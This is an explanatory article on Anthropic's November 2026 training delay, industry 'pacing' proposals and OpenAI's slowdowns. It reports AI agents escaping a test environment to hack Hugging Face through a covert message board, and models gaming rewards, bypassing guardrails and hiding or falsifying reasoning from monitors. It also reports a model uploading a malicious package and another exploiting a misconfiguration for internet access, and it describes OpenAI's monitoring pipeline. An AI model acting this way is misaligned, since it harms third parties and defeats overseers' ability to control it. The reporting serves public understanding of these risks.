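# Anthropic's November 2026 training delay and its call for rival AI companies to slow down

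## What is a training delay, and why were AI companies already talking about slowing down?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposed laws to slow the whole industry. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of a handful of companies that build frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. These companies compete hard, and they have generally believed that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals.

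The delay changed nothing for customers. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it affects a more powerful generation of models that Anthropic has not released, and that the current Claude models stay on sale.

### From pretraining to release

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer feeds the network text, code and other data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. After enough adjustments, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. A pretraining run can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months. Companies pay for these runs because models have consistently become more capable when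 trained with more computing power, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Amodei (2026) says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there is more than a decade of evidence for it.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program or solving a math problem. A grader, often another program, scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This stage does much to turn a text predictor into an agent, a system that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

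Staff and outside evaluators also test whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon, and they look for deception and other unwanted behaviour. Before releasing the model, the company usually uses it for its own coding and research. Fist and Khan, analysts at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. The company may then release the model gradually, starting with selected partners.

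In practice the stages overlap. Testing begins during training, and a company can run reinforcement learning on one model while it pretrains another. A lot of other work therefore continues during a training delay, which is a developer's decision to start a training stage later than planned.

| Stage postponed | What the postponement holds back | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next base model and everything the company would build on it | Reinforcement learning on existing base models, small experiments, internal use, releases, sales |
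| Reinforcement learning | New skill at long tasks, and the risks of letting a model act during training | Pretraining of another model, use of finished models |
| End of testing | Release, and internal use if the company's rules make it wait for results | Training of other models |
| Use inside the company | The model's help with the company's own research | Training and testing |
| Release | Access for customers, and for people who would misuse the model | Everything inside the company, including the model's work on its successor |

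A postponed release is the easiest kind of delay for outsiders to see, but it may do the least to slow research. Fist and Khan worry that if progress speeds up while companies withhold their best models, the gap between what a company has and what everyone else has could grow very wide. A pretraining delay comes at the start of a model's development instead. It doesn't affect current products, and its effects appear only months later, when the new model would otherwise have been ready. In the meantime, the company can keep improving the models it already has.

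Companies can also stop part of a stage. In August, OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning runs while smaller runs, evaluations and product work continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Readers therefore learn little from a report that a company has "paused training" unless they also know which stage it paused, for which model and at what scale.

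### What the extra time is for

Amodei gave two uses for the six weeks: better alignment and better security for the model's weights.

Alignment is how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes it as making AI systems behave in line with human values and intent. Alignment is difficult partly because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, and a model can earn one by doing the task well or by fooling the grader. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that a system's goals can also diverge from its developers' intentions in ways that show up only once it has more autonomy or capability.

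The security of model weights matters because anyone who copies them gets the trained model without paying to train it, and can try to train away the developer's safeguards. If a company slows down, a thief or rival government could also use stolen weights to catch up during the months the company had set aside for safety work.

A third idea behind the hurry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human work. Part of this has already happened. Amodei wrote in June that in four years AI had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Research judgement has been harder to automate than coding, but AI is getting better at it too. Fist and Khan describe a project in which Anthropic had its models propose and test hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance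 by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

If each generation of models shortens the wait for the next, people have less time to find the problems in each one. Fist and Khan say they cannot rule out weekly or even daily jumps as large as the one to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking alarmed governments and industry. They also give reasons why this might not happen. Research needs computing power as well as ideas, returns to research may diminish, and success in fields where a machine can check the answer, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work.

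### The companies in the race

American and Chinese companies lead frontier AI by a wide margin, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Among the American companies, Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei's announcement. Its offering raised $81 billion, which Ortutay reports was the largest on record. Anthropic's closest rival is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also develops its own models.

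xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, needs a word of explanation. Elon Musk founded it as a separate company, but it is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and writers have not settled on a name for it. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, calls it "SpaceX's xAI". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, simply introduces Musk as the chief executive of SpaceX. When Musk comments on the pace of AI, then, he does so as the head of a company with rockets and satellites to run besides.

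The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Moonshot AI with Kimi, Z.ai with GLM, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Several publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies.

### How "pacing" became the industry's word

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the leading laboratories stopped. Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

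By June 2026 Anthropic had moved some way towards supporting a slowdown. On 4 June it published a report on recursive self-improvement, which Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarised as a call on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. Anthropic's own wording was more careful. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it would be good for the world "to have the option" of slowing or pausing. Lawfare also quotes the company as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Fudan summary noted that Anthropic had filed for its stock market listing only days before the report.

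In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated on OpenAI's premises for the independent evaluator METR. They found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

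On 28 July, about a week after the break-in became public, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz printed the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need more time, but competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. Reporters reasonably connected the letter with the break-in given the dates, but its text concerns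 automated research and does not mention Hugging Face.

The letter had 1,134 signatories at publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison counted 1,324 within days. Amodei signed, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on workforce figures from LinkedIn, estimates that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages cover all employees, so they are a poor measure of opinion among researchers. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing the day after publication. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and Sam Altman,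 OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter used the word "pacing" rather than "pause" or "slowdown." Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, thought this let people sign without agreeing on how grave the danger is or whether the time to act had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected to that ambiguity. He thought a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean a few computer break-ins to one reader and the end of humanity to another.

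Others tried to define pacing more precisely. Fist and Khan proposed setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research that carry severe risks, then moving people and computing power away from those and towards safety research and practical uses of AI. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in comments reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that pacing means laboratories give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, not that they delay for a fixed period. By Toner's standard, Anthropic's delay should be judged by what has to be true before training starts, not by the figure of six weeks.

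By early September both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused parts of their training, and Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate on pacing, in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published.

Amodei set out a plan for pacing AI development on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also saw the Hugging Face break-in as a warning to every company, because similar though milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He feared that in six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked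 computers. He offered no calculation for this forecast. He defined pacing as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models and having outsiders confirm that they have done so, without halting training or technical progress. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

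1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outside assessors lasting access like an employee's. The assessors check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult, Amodei wrote, and would need government support.
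3. **Coordination with China.** In September Amodei wrote more broadly of authoritarian governments, and in November he named China. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the talks might begin with something in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls in place meanwhile.

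Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, some of which later made similar pledges. It did not control the plan's other steps. The evaluators matter to those steps because competitors have little reason to believe a company's promise to go slowly if nobody can check it.

Karpf, a critic of the essay, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objected to who would be in charge. He said Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's plan does give governments a role, because he wanted them to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

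## What did Anthropic delay, and what did it ask of its rivals?

In September, Amodei wrote about pacing mainly as something the whole industry should do. In his 30 November essay, he reported that Anthropic had begun doing some of it alone. The essay lists the training delay among the steps the company has taken, and the list follows an outline of a federal law that would bind every frontier developer.

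### The terms of the delay

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided its next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January. This is a fairly frank admission that, when the run was due to begin, Anthropic's security and alignment did not meet the standard it thought the new model needed.

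The delay will last at least six weeks. It could be longer, because Amodei gave no exact dates, and a run planned for 1 November that started on 31 January would be thirteen weeks late. Training will start in January at the earliest, and Ortutay reported Amodei as saying that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then.

The delay covers one large training run. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that smaller-scale research inside the company continues and will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which carries a long extract from TechCrunch. Developers use small experiments to find better data and training methods before they spend heavily on a large run. If Anthropic's researchers find improvements in December, the run that starts in January can use them,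 and the finished model may be less than six weeks behind where it would have been, though Amodei did not estimate how much time this would recover.

Both of his main reasons for the delay, security and alignment, have practical work behind them.

Anthropic is finding and fixing vulnerabilities in its own systems and has repaired more than 18,000 security issues so far, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It is also setting up highly restricted computing clusters, which few people and programs can reach, to train and run its most sensitive models. And it is replacing outside suppliers' software with software it builds itself, since a flaw in a supplier's code can give an attacker a way in. Claude is speeding up that rewriting, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a Chinese summary of the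 essay.

On alignment, Anthropic is cleaning its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. A model that learns to cheat on a badly built task may cheat elsewhere. 爱范儿 adds that before using major new algorithms in training, the company now checks how they affect a model's alignment and whether people will still be able to monitor the model.

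Much of this work is more useful before pretraining than after it. Cleaning the data later means either training again or trying to correct what the model has already learned from it. Weights are also worth stealing well before a run ends. A delay at this stage therefore makes sense given the reasons Amodei gave, though six weeks is a short time to rebuild a large company's software.

### Staff doubts and the question of a cause

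Amodei called the delay proactive and wrote that it was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. That denial covers events such as a theft of weights or an escape from a test environment, but not worry about what the next model might do. The new standard implies some worry of that kind.

He also did not claim that Anthropic had a clean record. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software.

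Six days before the essay, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

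The sources gave Mills two technical reasons for concern. More capable models are better at gaming the rewards used in reinforcement learning, and will bypass safety guardrails if cheating raises their score. They also show less of their written reasoning, which safety staff have relied on to catch bad intentions before a model acts. The most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

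An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. If this was the run that Amodei described on 30 November, Anthropic had decided to delay it before Axios published its article, so the article cannot have prompted the decision.

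The employees' doubts might have contributed to the delay, but nothing published so far shows that they did. The sources in the Axios account are anonymous, and Mills mostly reports on the two companies together, so a reader cannot tell how many of the worried employees work at Anthropic or whether they work on the delayed model. Their worries overlap with the alignment work that Amodei listed, and the people who set the new standard had very likely heard them.

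### The steps that came with the delay

Amodei also announced that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for capabilities research on later models. He considered this a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

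The wait adds a pause to the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. 爱范儿 reports that Amodei compared a legal waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which slow a chain reaction to keep it under control. The loop already partly exists at Anthropic. Ortutay writes that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' skill at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers believed help from AI explained much of the increase.

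Two weeks gives researchers some time to study a new model before it contributes to its successor. Amodei acknowledged that this is much less than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. The restriction is also partial, because staff may use a new model for safety and alignment research during the 14 days once it has passed a safety assessment, according to 爱范儿. Some of that research can also improve capabilities, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is more useful. How much the wait slows Anthropic will depend on which research its managers count as safety and alignment work.

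The staff transfers may have a longer effect than the training delay. In recent months Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work "for the indefinite future", Rojas reports, and it is now moving more than 100 others to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They come from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), and they include several of the company's most senior leads on capabilities, according to Constantin. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed to these moves as a reason to see the announcement as more than a delay. That seems right, because recalling a hundred specialists from new projects is harder than starting a postponed training run. Outsiders don't know how large the affected teams were, though, so they can't tell how much capability work Anthropic has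 given up.

Anthropic has also held back finished models. Constantin writes that it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which delayed some launches. These classifiers are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block exchanges that look like help with, for example, a cyberattack. Rojas reports that the company also did not allow full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing.

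Press accounts differ on whether the release pause is still in force. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) treats it as current, as does Constantin, but Rojas describes it in the past tense. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so the pause either began after that date or had already ended for those two models.

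Of all these steps, only the 14-day wait carries the word "experiment", and Amodei said that it may grow longer. The others are decisions that Anthropic has made or begun to carry out. They bind the company only as firmly as its own management chooses, and most of them come with a condition for ending them:

| Step | Status on 30 November | What would end or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | In effect | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security progress, in January at the earliest |
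| 14-day wait | Experiment, for each new model that advances the frontier | Anthropic's review of how the experiment goes |
| Staff transfers | Dozens of people moved, more than 100 moving | No end date announced |
| Hold on general releases | Announced as a pause; accounts differ on whether it continues | Better misuse classifiers |
| Limit on internal use of one model | Announced | More testing |
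| Security repairs | More than 18,000 issues fixed, other work continuing | No end date announced |

### What Amodei asked of other companies

News reports described the request to rivals in different ways. Gangwar wrote that Anthropic wants other AI laboratories to follow its example. Ortutay called the essay a call for an industry slowdown, and Constantin wrote that Amodei was asking Congress to make the industry slow down. None reported that Anthropic had asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other named company to postpone a training run by six weeks.

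In September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In the November essay, he wrote that at this stage "we" need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". In both sentences, "we" seems to cover everyone who builds frontier AI, and perhaps the governments that oversee them. He doesn't specify an amount or a date in either sentence.

Amodei wants rivals to take comparable steps voluntarily. He wrote that responsible practices at Anthropic would "encourage other companies to match us" through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. He attached no terms to this, and Anthropic did not make its delay depend on rivals delaying too. Amodei called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral", so rivals can decline to match them, and Anthropic can end them, without breaking any agreement.

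Amodei's most specific request is to lawmakers. He proposed five principles for a federal law, one of which would let government agencies block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such a law would make the start of training depend on a company's safety work, as Anthropic says it has now done for itself, rather than on a fixed wait such as six weeks. 爱范儿 reports that Amodei hopes the company's own steps will show legislators how this could work. He described them as first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, "steps which we hope to formalize over time".

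This explains why he spent so much of the essay on legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he warned the public not to trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. On that view, voluntary delays by rivals would be welcome but not enough. The Democrats, the lawmakers most likely to take up his proposals, did not yet control Congress when he published them. They take control of both houses in January, when Anthropic's delay could end.

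Amodei did not ask for a pause. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. About safety, he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", which leaves open the possibility that Anthropic might one day stop on its own.

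Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, though StanislavKrym's title describes it as "paused". Amodei uses "pause" to mean stopping the development of more capable AI generally. Anthropic has only postponed the start of pretraining for one model.

Mowshowitz (2026), who favours slowing down, finds this middle position unconvincing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that it rests on the belief that competent operations and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems that today's systems cause in practice, but he considers even the best current safety practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate" for much more capable systems. If he is right, the industry would still be moving too fast even if every company matched Anthropic's steps. The steps themselves give his description some support.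 Fixing software flaws, cleaning data and restricting access to computers are all good practice, but none of them would show that researchers know how to align a model much more capable than today's.

### What the announcement leaves out

Amodei did not name the delayed model or give a launch date for it. As of 3 December, Anthropic had not said publicly when pretraining would start, according to Rojas.

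Anthropic also published no test for when to resume, which is a more serious omission. It will do so when it is satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but Amodei did not say what would satisfy it. The 18,000 repaired security issues are evidence of a lot of work, but outsiders cannot tell from that count how serious the flaws were, how many remain, or whether a well-equipped government could still steal the weights. There is no comparable figure for alignment. Toner's standard for pacing is hard to apply because Anthropic has not told outsiders what its safety bar is.

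Anthropic also announced no outside check on the delay, and will itself judge whether it has met the standard it set. Amodei notes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, whose employee-like access would presumably let them see whether a large training run had started. But no account of the essay mentions a role for them in confirming the delay or approving its end.

Even a check on the start date would not show whether Anthropic would otherwise have begun in November, because only the company knows its earlier schedule. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and be moving its computers to their later training, as it would have done anyway. Public information doesn't rule this out. Anthropic released new models in September, October and November, so a gap before the next large run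 could be part of its normal cycle.

Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. This is a reasonable argument, especially since so many of the company's staff signed the July letter. It is less convincing if Amodei was generously describing a schedule that had already slipped for other reasons, rather than lying outright. An embedded evaluator could settle the matter if allowed to read and publish the original training plan.

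## How did OpenAI respond?

OpenAI published its own essay on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's. It proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, but by 5 December it had neither announced a training delay like Anthropic's nor ruled one out. OpenAI had already halted parts of its training twice in 2026, both times after its models had broken through security controls.

### The essay of 30 November

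OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Altman and Brockman believe that AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future. They consider this a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

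They call it imperative to continue making smarter AI. They write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems.

The limits rest on two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in full in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the essay. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond a capability threshold.

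Developers would have to agree on a way to measure capability and a first threshold. A company whose models reached the threshold would stop until it could show that its safeguards were good enough, then continue towards the next one. For the measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

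Mills's sources described strong internal models hiding or falsifying their written reasoning, so some unreleased models might already be near that threshold. OpenAI also monitors what its models do and some of their internal activity, so hidden reasoning wouldn't end monitoring altogether.

Altman also wrote on X that the limits can increase as confidence in safety measures grows "and as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The condition about human capabilities could be a large loophole. If people count as more capable because they have better AI to help them, progress in AI would itself raise the limit on AI.

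Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. At present, a company that halts a training run has to decide how long to wait without knowing what standards its rivals apply to their own runs. The essay says OpenAI's own halt in September came "at a real competitive cost".

The essay is much vaguer about how any of this would start. Constantin points out that it does not say where the first limit should be set, who would check that companies obey the rules, or what would happen to a company that broke them. It also gives no timetable, and Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

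Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is about right as a description of OpenAI's position on 30 November, because nothing in the two principles stopped the company from starting any training run the next day. It is less fair to the proposal itself, since a threshold that developers could not pass without proof of safeguards would be a real limit if they agreed on a number and let somebody enforce it.

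In the essay's boldest sentence, Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. Like Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in building AI safely, this promise depends on the company's own judgement of when it applies.

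### A ceiling instead of a speed limit

Reporters presented the two essays as a pair. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, wrote that Altman and Brockman "echoed those concerns". The essays do raise similar worries, but their remedies differ more.

The proposals are most similar on safeguards. OpenAI's second principle is nearly the same as the thresholds in Amodei's proposed federal law, except that Amodei would have government agencies enforce them.

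The two companies differ more on speed. Amodei wants to limit how fast capabilities grow, and Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait are both small attempts to do that. OpenAI's first principle instead sets a ceiling on capabilities, which would slow no company until one reached it. If the companies agreed on a threshold that the leading developer would reach in six months, every company could train as fast as its computers allowed until then. The leader would then have to wait for its rivals to catch up, perhaps for much longer than six weeks. A ceiling could therefore slow the industry more than a delay does, but only later, and only if the companies set it low enough to matter.

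OpenAI has not matched Anthropic's delay. It has instead made a proposal that would not require OpenAI to do anything until others agree. Amodei had not asked OpenAI to postpone a training run, so this is not a refusal.

The essay probably was not written as a reply to Amodei's. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* shows that Altman was already using its main theme in public early in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed shared limits and published the company's perplexity scores the week before, according to Constantin. 30 November was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, a natural date for a statement about the future of AI. OpenAI may have hurried the essay out when Amodei's appeared, but most of its ideas were older.

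Part of OpenAI's response dates from 8 June, four days after Anthropic's report on recursive self-improvement. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that the world should have an international organisation able to coordinate action on AI, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and expected AI systems to be doing a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that people will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. These systems would also speed up work on capabilities, the feedback loop that Amodei's 14-day wait is supposed to slow.

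### August: the hold on Astra and the reinforcement learning pause

OpenAI's first slowdown followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI described these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

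OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, but gave no dates for the pause. It had reason to choose this stage, because a model in reinforcement learning may already have access to sensitive systems and can do harm long before its release.

A discovery about a new model, Astra, added to the pressure. OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, set "Critical" as the top level for cybersecurity. Broadly, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this only the night before. It paused all internal work involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.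 Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's delay might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model because of its hacking ability. Nearly every earlier publicly known example of caution had concerned the release of a finished model, whereas OpenAI was restricting its own researchers.

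According to the 18 August statement, OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold as well as Astra. Staff were using smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. A significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

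*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) summarised the news as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. This is accurate but leaves out that OpenAI did not mention stopping any pretraining and that smaller training runs continued throughout. Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

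OpenAI used the time to put stronger barriers between its training jobs and the internet, and to extend its monitoring. In the new system, automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more capable AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the safety, security and research teams receive a serious alert and cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

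The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Unlike a two-week pause, this demand is ongoing, and it applies to every training run and test that the rules cover. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for research.

OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The company said the changes were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Pachocki described to reporters an "incredible feeling of urgency" to improve safeguards and to prepare for the same developments outside OpenAI.

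OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest run on 28 August and announced the restart four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). There it also confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. By then OpenAI was holding back some smaller experimental runs, although smaller runs had continued in mid-August while the largest was on hold.

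OpenAI cited a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that Astra was better aligned. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test itself after an incident it had studied closely, and a model that avoids one known kind of misconduct may still misbehave in other ways.

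### September: a message to staff and a second halt

By early September, OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about slowing down with others. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), published on 9 September, reflected this in its title.

Altman told employees at an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, though agreement could be difficult, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, citing a Bloomberg report. Siddiqui links the change of tone to warnings from former researchers, resignations and the disclosures about escaping agents. The report appeared on 11 September, the day before Amodei's first pacing essay, so Altman was not following Amodei's lead.

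OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, because Astra was so popular that the company was short of computing power. Siddiqui's article treats this as part of a "double-pause", though OpenAI's reason was different from Anthropic's.

After Amodei's essay appeared, Altman publicly supported pacing. He accepted that a greater focus on safety would involve tradeoffs, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg report from 14 September. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations and shared standards, matched Anthropic's pledge on outside evaluators, and added that pacing does not mean stopping. Later that month, Altman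 made the case for shared standards to the United Nations Security Council.

OpenAI then had to halt its own work again after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, which it was not supposed to have. The company contained the incident and stopped training and testing its most capable models, reportedly for 11 days. Work resumed on 1 October, so the halt would have begun around 20 September.

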